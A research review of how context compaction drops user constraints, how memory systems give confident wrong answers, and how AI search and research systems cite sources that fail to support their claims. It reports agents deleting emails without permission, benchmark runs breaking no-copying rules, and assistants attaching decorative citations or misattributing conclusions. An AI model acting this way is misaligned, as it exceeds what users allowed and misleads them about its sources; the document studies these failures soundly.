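A Bloom filter comes close to this limit, using about 1.44 times the minimum space, or 18 kilobytes in this example. It starts as a row of zeros. To record an item, the software uses several fixed functions to compute positions in the row and writes a 1 at each. To check an item later, it computes the same positions. If any holds a 0, the item was never recorded. If all hold a 1, the item was probably recorded, although other items might have filled those positions by chance.

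Tirmazi and colleagues used this standard to test Anthropic's compaction service for developers, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the model. They put a set of 15,000 web addresses, about 500,000 tokens, into the history. In the compaction prompt, they told the model that it would later have to say whether given addresses were in the set, and that it could use any representation it liked. After compaction, they tested it on 100 addresses from the set and 100 others. They ran the test three times with different addresses, and also ran a control in which the model kept the full list.

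| Run | Size of text kept | False "yes" rate | False "no" rate | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14.3 kilobits | 4% | 97% | 50.5% |
| Second | 13.6 kilobits | 28% | 79% | 53.5% |
| Third | 14.8 kilobits | 48% | 63% | 55.5% |
| Full list kept | 7,280 kilobits | 0% | 4% | 2% |

The summaries were about 1.8 kilobytes each, far smaller than 18 kilobytes, so a 1% error rate was impossible. But a Bloom filter the size of a summary would be wrong on about 32% of the questions, while the model did no better than chance. In the control, the model could answer when it had the list, so the errors came from the compaction.

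The summaries describe the kinds of addresses in the set, such as fake PayPal pages, Canadian hockey sites and addresses that spread malware. This works for most documents, but it doesn't help in deciding whether one particular address was on the list. Copying addresses wouldn't have helped either, since only about 30 of the 15,000 would fit in 1,800 characters, assuming addresses of average length.

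The answer format in this test allowed only "yes" or "no", so the model couldn't abstain or express uncertainty. All three summaries it was given contain a warning that the full list doesn't fit and that later answers will be unreliable, and one includes the phrase "I will have to guess". The result measures how much information survived. It doesn't establish that the model would have guessed if it had been free to decline, and it covers only one service, one model and one kind of question.

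### Instructions that disappear

Users often give an agent an instruction early on and expect it to remember. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) calls such an instruction a side constraint if it governs how the agent does the task and stays in force afterwards. For example, a user might tell an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until the user says so.

They tested this case in 100 sessions with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Before compaction, it never deleted emails without permission. At about 100,000 tokens the software compacted the history, and the user then sent a message such as "continue", which didn't authorise any deletions. The agent then deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions.

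Only 25 of the 100 summaries included the constraint. The agent deleted emails in two of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%), which suggests that the missing constraint was the main cause. It probably wasn't the only cause, because the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions when the user repeated the constraint in the first message after compaction. In one session, the summary had changed the entire task to deleting promotional emails and spam, and repeating one instruction may not be enough to correct that. The message to continue could also have prompted some of the deletions by itself.

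The larger test, called ConPact, inserts one of 15 constraints into the first user message of a long history and checks whether it is still there after compaction. On average, only 17% of the constraints survived. Keeping only the last five turns preserved almost none, because the constraint was in the first turn. The best summariser, GPT-5.4 mini, kept 98% on one set of histories but only 6.7% on another.

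Some of these histories are artificial. The chat histories, where retention was lowest, join an average of 128 separate conversations into one, and a summariser could reasonably treat an instruction from the first conversation as no longer relevant. But retention was also low in research sessions that had not been combined. In 126 real coding sessions, where the constraint came from the original bug report, no method's retention exceeded 28.6%.

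The length of the history had a large effect on retention. On one set, retention reached about 90% for histories of 10,000 tokens and fell steadily as they grew to 100,000, while the summaries stayed about the same length. At 100,000 tokens, the summariser had to find one sentence in ten times as much text and fit ten times as much into the same space. Compacting earlier might therefore preserve more each time, but it would also mean compacting more often.

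Changes in wording helped a little. In sessions with many tool calls, marking the constraint as important raised retention from 24.4% to 38.3% with one of the prompts. An explicit instruction to preserve every lasting constraint also raised retention, but it stayed below 40% on the chat histories. Constraints near the end of the history were retained more often than those at the start.

The method that worked kept constraints in a list separate from the summary. A small model reads each user message as it arrives and copies any lasting constraint to the list. After each compaction, the software attaches the list to the summary. This preserved 90.3% to 95.1% of the constraints, depending on the type of history. With the list, the model picked the permitted option in 93% to 96% of two-option questions, compared with about 54%, close to chance, without it.

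The separate list has two advantages over a better prompt. The small model looks for one kind of thing in one short message, so it doesn't have to find a sentence in a long history. The list also isn't summarised, so later compactions can't gradually remove items from it. However, it covers only what users say, so a limitation that the agent discovers in a file or a test result could still be lost if the summary omits it.

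### Files the agent can reread

Despite what compaction loses, agents that compact frequently often do not do badly at long tasks, as Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. They ran OpenCode on tasks that take hours: reproducing machine-learning papers, rebuilding command-line programs from scratch, and training small language models. They triggered compaction at different points between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. At the lowest setting, the two GPT models compacted an average of 15 and 28 times per run, compared with about twice or less at the highest.

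Scores barely changed for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the two informative models with million-token windows. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller window, scored 0.38 on the paper-reproduction tasks with the earliest compaction and about 0.60 when compaction came later. The study had few tasks and usually two runs of each, so it could have missed small differences.

No alternative consistently beat a plain summary written by the working model. Clearing old tool results made little difference on the papers. Having a smaller model write the summary lowered GPT-5.4's score on them from 0.59 to 0.43 but left Claude Opus 4.6's about the same. Saving the complete history to a file and giving its location in the summary did not help either.

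Salle and colleagues attribute the stable scores to the tasks. A coding agent's progress is mostly saved in the program it is writing, so it can reread its files after a compaction and carry on. The goal is also fixed, and no user interrupts with new instructions. They cite an earlier experiment in which a GPT-5 agent that used compaction scored 70.5 on a web-research test but only 0.1 on a task whose answer depended on almost every line of the input.

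*CompAct-Bench* (2026) found much heavier losses. It takes search, coding and office tasks that an agent reliably solves with its full history, then compacts the history and has the agent continue. The agent succeeded 56.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.0% to 68.5% depending on which model wrote the summary. Because the agent almost always solved these tasks before compaction, its score could only fall, which may exaggerate the drop a little, but not by over 40 points. The compression was also aggressive. Stable scores on one set of benchmarks therefore don't show that compaction preserves performance in general.

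The program-building tasks also came with three rules: the agent must not copy the original program, must not use the internet, and must write its own implementation. These rules were only in the first message, so the agent couldn't recover them by rereading the files. Although the summary prompt included an instruction to keep lasting constraints, an average of 0.92 of the three rules were missing after the first compaction and 1.93 by the tenth.

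Averaged over all compactions, Claude Opus 4.6's summaries were missing 0.51 rules, compared with 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex's. This difference may account for part of the increase over time, since Claude compacted less often and would have contributed fewer of the late summaries. Losing the rules didn't explain the cheating, because the runs that broke the rules had started to do so before their first compaction.

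Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real sessions between users and a coding agent, in which 81% of the users' constraints survived the next compaction. This figure is not directly comparable with the 17% from ConPact because the two studies counted different things. More than a third of the constraints in the real sessions described a feature to build, and only 6.2% of those disappeared, compared with 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of instructions about what to leave alone. ConPact tests only rules for behaviour, not descriptions of the product. It also relied mostly on smaller open models, whereas the real sessions came from Claude Code.

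Both studies suggest that a summary written to help an agent continue will favour what the agent needs for the next step. Such a summary may omit an instruction not to touch a certain folder, because the agent can continue without it until the work involves that folder.

### Conclusions that enter through the summary

Compaction can also add content. A summariser asked for decisions and next steps may interpret the task, and the agent cannot later distinguish those interpretations from recorded facts. Min and Chen checked whether each of 26,881 entries in 667 summaries had a source in the tool results or the previous summary.

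| Section of the summary | Entries without a source |
|---|---|
| Exact identifiers | 3.4% |
| Constraints and rules | 11.1% |
| Decisions | 21.0% |
| Remaining work | 67.7% |
| Pending user requests | 86.1% |

These figures overstate the problem. The agent could still see the user's request in full, so the request didn't count as a source, and even an accurate restatement of it could count as unsupported. An unsupported plan may also be a good one. Min and Chen therefore traced failed runs back to the actions that caused them. In 29 of 35 failures, the agent had carried out a particular entry in the summary. Of those entries, 22 had no support in any tool result, and three contradicted a tool result.

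In one case, a user asked the agent to send a friend film titles "as per their request". The friend had asked for only some of the films in the user's notes. The summary said only that the film list still had to be sent, and the agent sent every title. In other cases, the summary presented a partial result as complete, which is the same mistake as reading 20 of 400 inspection reports and writing about all of them.

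Removing the entries that lacked a source raised the share of tasks the agent solved in all three attempts by 2.1% to 8.9% across four combinations of model and benchmark. A single cleanup isn't enough, because the summariser adds new unsupported decisions and plans each time it writes a summary. Only about a fifth of them reappear in the next one.

### Wrong answers and abstentions after compaction

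Most of this research measures whether instructions survive or whether an agent finishes its task. An agent that disobeys an instruction by deleting an email hasn't stated a false conclusion. The few tests that measure answers have mixed results.

Zahn and Chana compressed 2,000 of their drug facts into a summary of about 3,000 characters and asked Claude about 20 of them. It answered eight correctly and said it didn't have the information for the other twelve. This is the desired behaviour, but twelve abstentions are a small sample. A model that guessed wrongly on 22% of such questions would still abstain on all twelve in one trial out of twenty. The eight correct answers are puzzling, because a summary that preserved 40% of the facts would have fewer than four characters for each. The facts in the questions may have been unusually easy to keep.

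In the same study, instructions disappeared without any such warning. The researchers scattered 20 project decisions, such as a retry limit of seven instead of the usual three, through an 88-turn conversation. Of these, 91% survived one compaction, 62% survived two, and 46% survived three. Zahn and Chana report that the model kept working with full confidence and broke the forgotten rules. The difference makes sense because a direct question about a missing fact reveals the gap, while nothing prompts a model to look for a missing rule about retries.

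A summary that preserves a wrong conclusion is more dangerous than one that preserves nothing. Kwon (2026), in *Reclaim Evaluation*, shows this with simple arithmetic. A customer buys seven notebooks at $4 each and nine pens at $2 each, for a total of $46, but a false note in the conversation lists the pens' subtotal as $27, so the model arrives at $55. The memory passed to the next session contains only "the total is $55". When the user then says that the pens' subtotal was wrong and asks for the correct total, the model can't work it out because it no longer has the prices.

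The models declined to answer when the memory was empty. When it held the old total, four of the eight models sometimes stated a wrong figure. Grok 4.3 did so 57% of the time and a DeepSeek model 83%. The other four, from OpenAI and Anthropic, always declined. These included GPT-4o mini, a small model, so the difference seems to depend more on how a developer trains its models than on their size.

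Many software tools require an answer to be a number, and the models that had declined to answer stopped declining under that requirement. GPT-5.4 then repeated the old total 72% of the time, Claude Opus 4.8 85% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 every time. When the memory was empty and a number was still required, no model ever produced that total, though the numbers they made up were also wrong. In another test, on real dialogues about bookings, Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes labelled a remembered time as unverified in its explanation but still entered it as the answer. A program that reads only the answer would miss that warning.

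Kwon built these memories from templates and planted most of the errors, so the percentages aren't estimates of how often real summaries cause confident mistakes. The effect was weaker when the models had made the original errors themselves. The experiment does show that the same model can abstain or give a false answer depending on what its memory preserved.

Results for longer-term memory systems are less reassuring. These systems save notes or passages from past conversations and retrieve some of them for each question, so they combine the risks of summarising with those of search. *MedMemoryBench* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve of them, all running on GPT-5.1, with 1,939 questions about the year-long medical histories of 20 invented patients. Depending on the system, they gave 60% to 92% of their wrong answers confidently instead of abstaining. The system that retrieved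 the largest part of the relevant notes still gave 83% of its wrong answers this way.

The medical test doesn't report the same measure for GPT-5.1 with the full conversations, so it can't show how much of the overconfidence comes from the memory. An error could also arise when the system writes a note, updates one or answers the question. *HaluMem* (2025) therefore tests these three stages separately, and it found problems with coverage, accuracy and updating before the answering stage.

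### Keeping the source

In Kwon's experiment, when a memory of the same length kept the prices and dropped the total, the models recovered the right answer 99% to 100% of the time once the user pointed out the mistake. Padding the bad memory with extra text didn't help, so the content made the difference. A model can work out a conclusion again from its source, but not the reverse. When a weaker model wrote such memories from a one-line instruction, recovery fell to between 49% and 88%. The method also stops working when the source is too long to fit.

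Agents can avoid that limit by leaving the source in storage and choosing what to read after the question arrives. The communication theorem doesn't apply then, because Bob can in effect tell Alice what he needs. In *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents*, the software selects parts of the full archive for each request, so a passage left out at one step can return at the next. In long coding sessions with one model, 70% of steps brought back something the previous step had omitted. *LANTERN* (2026) applies the same idea to conversations. Its best version recovered 78.3% of 1,894 facts within 6,000 characters.

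Searching an archive has the same difficulties as other retrieval. Zahn and Chana stored each fact in a database under an exact key, such as the name of a drug and the property in question, and answered all 20 of their test questions correctly. This works when the question contains the key. On groups of nearly identical documents that differed only in details such as a trial's year and result, ordinary search by meaning ranked the right document first only 20% of the time. An agent that picks the wrong document will have a real source with a precise figure that answers a slightly different question.

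## Cited answers whose sources do not support them

Readers can check an answer against its citations only if the cited pages exist and contain what the answer attributes to them. The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews*, a reprint of a 2026 New York Times article, describes a wrong answer with three links, none of which reliably supported it. Google's AI Overviews are model-written summaries that appear above its search results. For a search asking when Bob Marley's home became a museum, the overview gave 1987. It linked to a Facebook page where Marley's daughter had posted photos of a visit with no opening date, a travel blog that was vague about the date, and a Wikipedia article that gave both 1986 and 1987. The museum opened on May 11, 1986, as a Jamaican newspaper reported the next day.

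### Four kinds of citation fault

A citation can point to a source that doesn't exist, is irrelevant to the claim, supports only part of it, or contradicts it.

Invented sources are the easiest to catch. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the links from ten systems and looked up the dead ones in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They counted a dead link as invented if the archive had no copy. The share of invented links ranged from 3.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 13.3% for Google's deep research agent, which searches over many steps and writes a long report with citations. Some of these links may have pointed to real pages that the archive never captured. Of the links from OpenAI's deep research agent, 10.1% were dead, but about two-thirds of those had once worked.

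Those systems date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may invent fewer sources. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026), researchers checked 641 references from three mid-2025 systems. Of these, 22 were to papers that don't exist, and 408 were to real papers but had at least one detail wrong. The researchers also checked 40 references from ChatGPT Pro 5.5 and found no errors, but those references came from only one of the study's eight projects.

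A model can cite a real paper that does not support its claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test on unsolved biomedical questions, used a model to judge whether cited papers supported the claims attached to them. Of DeepSeek-V4's 3,342 citations to real papers, 41.2% fully supported the claim, 45.8% supported part of it and 13.1% were to the wrong paper. The judge read only titles and abstracts, so it would have missed any support that appeared only in the body of a paper.

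Partial support is harder to notice because the cited page is on the right topic and often uses the same words as the claim. A trial in which a drug may have lowered blood pressure in twelve patients only partly supports the claim that the drug lowers blood pressure. If the overstated summaries described earlier linked to the original papers, those papers would likewise only partly support them.

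An answer can contradict its source even when the search finds the right page. Google's system was asked when Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, and it linked to the organisation's own site, which lists Ma among its 165 inductees. The overview nevertheless stated that there was no record of his induction.

A checker also needs a label for pages it couldn't open, since a page behind a paywall may or may not support the claim. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, has such a label, and its judge gives separate verdicts on whether the citation supports the claim and whether the claim is true. A citation still fails if its source doesn't support the claim, even when other sources show that the claim is true.

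### Measuring support in a four-claim answer

Suppose the staff assistant from the parental leave example writes four statements and cites three files. File A is the policy for permanent employees, file B is the contractor handbook, and file C is the memo about the coming review.

| Statement | Files cited | Files that support it |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent employees get sixteen weeks of paid parental leave. | A | A |
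| Contractors get most family benefits. | A | B |
| Contractors get sixteen weeks of paid parental leave. | A, B | None |
| The company will review its leave policy. | C | C |

Citation accuracy is the share of citations whose source supports the statement they are attached to. Let $C_{ij}$ be 1 if statement $i$ cites source $j$ and 0 otherwise, and let $S_{ij}$ be 1 if source $j$ supports statement $i$. Then

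$$\text{citation accuracy}=\frac{\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}S_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}}=\frac{2}{5}=40\%$$

A statement counts as unsupported if none of the listed sources supports it, whichever ones it cites. Only the claim about sixteen weeks for contractors meets that definition, so one of the four statements, or 25%, is unsupported. The statement about family benefits has the wrong citation, but it isn't counted because the three files do contain support for it.

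One measure can change without the other. If the assistant deleted its three bad citations, citation accuracy would rise from 40% to 100%, but the share of unsupported statements would still be 25%. Some studies instead report citation recall, the share of statements that their own citations support. Here, citation recall is 50%. None of these figures depends on whether the statements are true.

### DeepTRACE and deep research agents

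In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) applied these measures to public search and research systems in August 2025. They asked 303 questions, 168 about debated issues and 135 from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. GPT-5 split each answer into statements and set aside those that didn't help answer the question, such as introductions. Software recorded which sources each statement cited and downloaded the pages. GPT-5 then judged whether each source supported each statement, for about 80,000 pairs in all. These steps filled in the two grids of ones and zeros used in the formula.

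For the debate questions, the researchers called an answer one-sided if it didn't include points both for and against. They called it overconfident if it was one-sided and got the highest of five scores for how confident it sounded. All figures below are percentages. The first five systems are deep research agents or similar modes, and the last is GPT-5 with ordinary web search.

| System | One-sided | Overconfident | Unsupported statements | Citation accuracy |
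|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 54.7 | 15.2 | 12.5 | 79.1 |
| YouChat deep research | 63.1 | 19.6 | 74.6 | 72.3 |
| Perplexity deep research | 63.1 | 5.6 | 97.5 | 58.0 |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8 | 0.0 | 90.2 | 62.1 |
| Gemini deep research | 80.1 | 11.2 | 53.6 | 50.3 |
| GPT-5 web search | 69.7 | 16.4 | 58.9 | 31.4 |

GPT-5 did far better as a deep research agent than with ordinary search, so how a system searches and writes seems to matter, as well as which model it uses. A measured tone did not indicate that the sources supported an answer. Copilot never gave a one-sided answer with the highest confidence score, yet its sources failed to support 90.2% of its relevant statements.

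One-sidedness is harder to interpret, because some of the imbalance comes from the question. One of the questions was "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", which naturally invites a list of reasons. An answer that also mentioned the other side would still serve the reader better.

The highest figures for unsupported statements also need careful interpretation. Perplexity's 97.5% covers only the statements that GPT-5 counted as relevant, which were 22.5% of the total, or about seven of the roughly 30 in an average report. That rate would mean that most reports had no supported relevant statement. But the reports also averaged about six citations, and 58% of citations were accurate, or three or four per report. These results can both be true if most of the accurate citations were attached to statements that GPT-5 had not counted as relevant, or if the averages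 hide large differences between reports.

GPT-5's judgments of whether sources supported claims had a correlation of only 0.62 with human judgments on 100 examples. The researchers give two values for Gemini's citation accuracy, 50.3% in their table and 40.3% in their discussion. Such errors can't easily explain the large gap between GPT-5's 12.5% and the other agents' rates, but they make small differences between systems unreliable.

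### Newer models and longer searches

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models that used web search to write reports with citations. For each citation, they checked whether the link worked, whether the page was relevant, and whether the page supported the facts in the sentence. Among the eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and over 80% of pages were relevant. But the share of citations that supported the facts ranged from 38.9% for GPT-5 Mini to 76.8% for Claude Opus 4.5.

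Newer versions weren't reliably better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54.2%, well below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 47.7%, compared with 58.8% for GPT-5.2. The method was rather strict, because when a citation came at the end of a passage, the software applied it to every uncited sentence before it, though the citation may have belonged to only some of them.

The researchers then varied how many times two of the models could use their search tools. The table gives the percentage of citations that supported the facts.

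| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
| 10 | 45.9 | 74.4 |
| 50 | 38.0 | 61.2 |
| 100 | 37.2 | 58.7 |
| 150 | 16.7 | 57.9 |

Over the same range, at least 92% of links worked and at least 92% of pages were relevant, so the models kept finding suitable pages but matched facts to them less accurately. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models had too much information to combine, which would fit the decline in accuracy that long contexts cause in other tasks. Longer searches may also have led to more detailed claims, which are harder to support. Either way, a report based on a hundred searches isn't necessarily better supported than one based on two.

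### Where support is lost inside a research system

A model can attach a citation to a statement that it didn't take from the cited passage. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature* (2026) describes work by van Dort and Heuss, who examined the internal computation of a model that answers from retrieved passages. They found that choosing to cite a passage and actually drawing the statement from it are separable.

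Deep research systems add more points where a claim can stop matching its cited source, because several agents handle the text before it reaches the report. *Who is the Agent to Blame* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examines three open-source systems: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. In all three, searcher agents condense web pages, researcher agents write notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the report. MS-Agent also has a reporter agent that drafts chapters.

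The study compared each agent's sentences with the text that the agent had received, rather than with the original web pages. This separates an agent's own mistakes from those it inherited. A model judge looked for four faults in order:

- The agent's input doesn't support the sentence, which the researchers call a hallucination.
- The input supports the sentence, but only through text that had no citation.
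- The input had the necessary citations, but the agent left them all out.
- The agent kept some citations, but not enough to support the sentence.

The table gives the percentage of sampled sentences or extracts with a fault, using 20 research questions.

| Step | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher, copied extracts | 3.8 | 6.4 | – |
| Searcher, written summaries | 62.0 | 0.9 | 14.9 |
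| Researcher | 70.8 | 46.6 | 50.0 |
| Reporter | – | 61.6 | – |
| Orchestrator | 30.9 | 16.8 | 92.5 |

Agents that handled one page at a time did best. AI-Q's searcher was accurate when it copied extracts from a page, but not when it summarised all the results of a query together. Errors seem to begin when a model has to combine several sources and keep track of which source each fact came from.

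Many of these errors never reach the reader, because the report uses only some of the notes. Hirsch and colleagues therefore traced each unsupported sentence in the final reports back to the agent that introduced the error. If the orchestrator's input supported the sentence and its citations, they checked the agent that had written that input, and so on. In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors came from the orchestrator and 14.8% from the researchers. In MS-Agent, 52.6% came from the orchestrator and the rest from the reporter. In TrajectoryKit, all of them came from the orchestrator.

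Tracing errors backwards makes the last step look somewhat worse than it is, because the search stops at the first fault it finds. If a researcher invents a figure and the orchestrator then drops the citation, the error counts against the orchestrator. The results are a better guide to where a final check would catch errors than to where each error began.

The systems also made different kinds of errors. About 70% of the AI-Q orchestrator's errors involved citations, and the other 30% were hallucinations. Almost all of the MS-Agent orchestrator's errors involved citations, and its reports sometimes cited the reporter's notes instead of a web page. In TrajectoryKit, 95% of the errors were hallucinations, often a precise statistic attached to a real source that didn't contain it. This difference may be because TrajectoryKit uses a small model throughout, while the other two use stronger models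 for their orchestrators. Nobody has tested this by running the same system with different models.

In one pattern of error, a searcher agent invents a claim, and the researcher and orchestrator agents repeat it accurately. Both later agents do their jobs correctly, but the reader still gets a cited claim that its source does not support.

In a test of the diagnosis, AI-Q's orchestrator received copied extracts instead of the researchers' notes, and citation recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7% on 50 questions. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information raised recall almost as much, to 69.6%. The standard errors were three to four points, so the gains are uncertain. The judge is also imperfect, and agreed with human labels on 76% of 50 sentences.

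### Google's AI Overviews

Even short answers often cite sources that don't fully support them. At the request of The New York Times, the company Oumi ran 4,326 Google searches in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had moved AI Overviews from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with known answers. Accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, but The Star reports that the share of correct answers that their links didn't fully support also rose, from 37% to 56%.

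In Oumi's own account, *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026), those last two figures are instead shares of all overviews, right or wrong, and cover only the 158 questions for which Oumi could compare both versions. Dividing by the correct overviews alone gives about 42% and 60%. Chance is an unlikely explanation for a rise this large, but the comparison covers far fewer searches than readers might assume from the headline number.

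Of the 1,609 overviews in the larger Gemini 3 sample, 39% were correct and fully supported, 52% were correct but contained at least one unsupported claim, and 9% were wrong. Two-thirds of the claims were supported, but an overview made about three claims on average, so most overviews contained at least one that was not. Oumi checked every claim for support but graded correctness only on the question asked, so the unsupported claim in a correct overview could be a side detail.

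Google objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't resemble what people search for. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* adds that SimpleQA's creators kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong, which makes errors more likely. Webb replies that Gemini's score on Google's corrected version of the test is within about three percentage points of its score on the original. Wrong answers in the test would affect the accuracy figures but not the figures for support, which compare claims only with their sources. The objection that the questions don't resemble real searches applies to both sets of figures.

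Automated grading adds uncertainty. GPT-5 judged whether the answers were correct, and an Oumi model judged whether the cited sources supported them. Oumi checked its model by hand on 25 correct overviews and found few mistakes, but the sample was small. Oumi also sells tools for building such models. The comparison covered only the passages that Google's links highlighted, so support elsewhere on a page would have counted as missing. Google can generate a different overview for the same search seconds later, which makes individual examples hard to reproduce.

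Two larger studies give very different rates. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) used trending searches and checked 98,020 claims. *Does the Citation Matter* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) used 3,611 health questions, many of them long and detailed.

| Study | Date of searches | Questions | Claims without support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webb | February 2026 | Difficult facts | 33% |
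| Xu and colleagues | March–April 2026 | Trending searches | 11% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | September 2026 | Health | 43% of cited claims |

Differences in the questions probably explain some of the gap, and differences in the judges may too. Both of the higher rates come from judgments by Oumi's models. Agnoli and colleagues compared an earlier version with human coders on 100 statements and found 19 disagreements. In 16 of them, the humans had found support that the model missed. After correcting for such errors, they still estimated a rate of 43%. There is therefore no single rate of unsupported claims for AI Overviews, but none of the studies found a negligible one.

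Of the 11% of claims that Xu and colleagues found unsupported, 7.0 percentage points were claims that the retrieved text didn't address, and 4.1 were claims that contradicted or conflicted with the cited pages. One of the health overviews contained advice for a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, but none of the cited pages gave that advice. A further 20.8% of all statements in the health study were factual claims with no citation.

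Better sources wouldn't necessarily fix this, since Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of the cited sites had little to do with whether they supported the claims. Agnoli and colleagues found that support was also unrelated to how accurate doctors judged an overview to be. But *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that claims were less factual when no retrieved page supported them. That study compared single claims, while Agnoli and colleagues compared whole overviews, which could hide a link between support and accuracy. The 2026 study also found that some claims rested on search results the model had read but not cited. For ChatGPT, these claims had a factuality score of 3.33, close to the 3.47 for claims with a supporting citation beside them, so a missing citation is weaker evidence of an error than missing support.

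### News answers graded by journalists

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC used journalists rather than automated judges in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Staff at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded 2,709 answers that the free versions of four assistants generated in May and June 2025. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers and a significant sourcing problem in 31%. The EBU was still citing these figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

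The rate of sourcing problems was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. These figures include answers with no sources, so they aren't rates of unsupported claims. Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers. In 54%, it made source claims that were wrong or impossible to verify, such as crediting a broadcaster while linking to a different outlet. No other assistant did this in more than 4% of answers. All the assistants were asked to use that broadcaster's material where possible, and the report suggests that Gemini may have claimed to do so without actually doing it.

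The journalists also found citations that seemed to be included only to make answers look well sourced. When asked about the name "Gulf of America", Perplexity listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT but referred to only three. The other six included articles about first-class train seats and a mumps outbreak. The Finnish broadcaster Yle used the term "ceremonial citations" for references that don't support the claims they are attached to.

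In another case, Perplexity was asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute. It found nothing about this on the website of Georgia's public broadcaster, then answered that, according to the broadcaster, he had not. Perplexity treated an incomplete search as evidence that the salute had not happened, and attributed that conclusion to a news organisation that had never reported it.

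## Why people accept unsupported conclusions

A citation that doesn't support its claim misleads readers only if they accept the claim. The contractor who asked about parental leave might read "sixteen weeks", see two linked files and book the time off without opening either. Researchers have studied this kind of acceptance by measuring four outcomes, which are easy to confuse because people call them all trust.

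| Outcome | What a study records | What the contractor might do |
|---|---|---|
| Stated trust | A rating of an answer | Rate the answer 6 out of 7 for accuracy |
| Preference | A choice between two answers | Prefer it to a reply that the files don't settle the question |
| Change of belief | Confidence in a claim before and after reading | Go from 30% to 80% sure of sixteen weeks |
| Correct reliance | Acting on right answers and rejecting wrong ones | Phone the personnel office and learn that the answer is wrong |

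Correct reliance is the only one of the four outcomes that depends on whether the answer was right. A rise in any of the other three is welcome if the answer is right and harmful if it isn't. The outcomes can also differ for the same answer, since someone may rate it highly and still check it before acting.

### Links, highlighting and stated trust

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 American adults Google's AI-written answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. The wording was the same for everyone, but the presentation differed between six groups. One group saw only the answer. Four others each saw it with one of the following additions: links to sources, coloured highlighting, a percentage of users who had found such answers helpful, or an explanation of the technology. The sixth group saw it laid out as an ordinary search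 result, with a notice that AI had not written it.

Participants rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities, including accuracy and completeness, and the researchers averaged the ratings into a trust score. Participants also rated how willing they were to share the answer with a friend. The table compares each version with the plain AI answer.

| Version | Trust | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
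| With links | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| With highlighting | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| With a helpfulness percentage | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| With an explanation of the technology | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| Presented as ordinary search | +0.04 | +0.14 |

Links raised trust by less than a tenth of a point, and this small effect didn't depend on the quality of the links. When the researchers replaced one link in an answer with a broken or irrelevant one, trust fell by only 0.02 points, a difference that could easily be chance. Participants who had links spent about six seconds longer on each page, but nothing in their ratings suggested that they had noticed the bad ones. Because the researchers replaced only one link per answer, the result may not hold for answers whose links are all bad.

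One of Google's original answers, to a question about government policy to fight inflation, was already faulty. It included measures against deflation, the opposite problem, and linked to an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Links significantly raised trust in that answer too.

The low-confidence highlighting seems to have caused the drop in trust that Li and Aral attribute to both high- and low-confidence highlighting. Green marked statements for which Google had probably found similar content, and orange marked those for which it had found different content or none. Participants saw either both colours or orange alone, never green alone. Answers with only orange scored 0.34 points lower than answers with both. If the two versions appeared about equally often, the average drop of 0.16 implies a drop of roughly 0.33 for orange alone and none for both colours together. Participants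 may have been right to trust the orange-only answers less, since the researchers had put the orange on claims for which they had found conflicting evidence online.

The weakest main finding is that people trust AI search less than ordinary search. The gap was only 0.04 points, and the analysis treats each person's nine ratings as independent evidence. When the researchers randomly reshuffled the group assignments, a gap at least that large appeared 27% of the time. The effect of links on trust passed this check, as did the finding that people were more willing to share results they believed came from ordinary search.

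The researchers generated the helpfulness percentages at random. The percentages had almost no effect on average because the effects of high and low figures cancelled out. Answers with a figure between 5% and 35% scored 0.21 points lower than answers with one between 65% and 95%, more than twice the effect of links.

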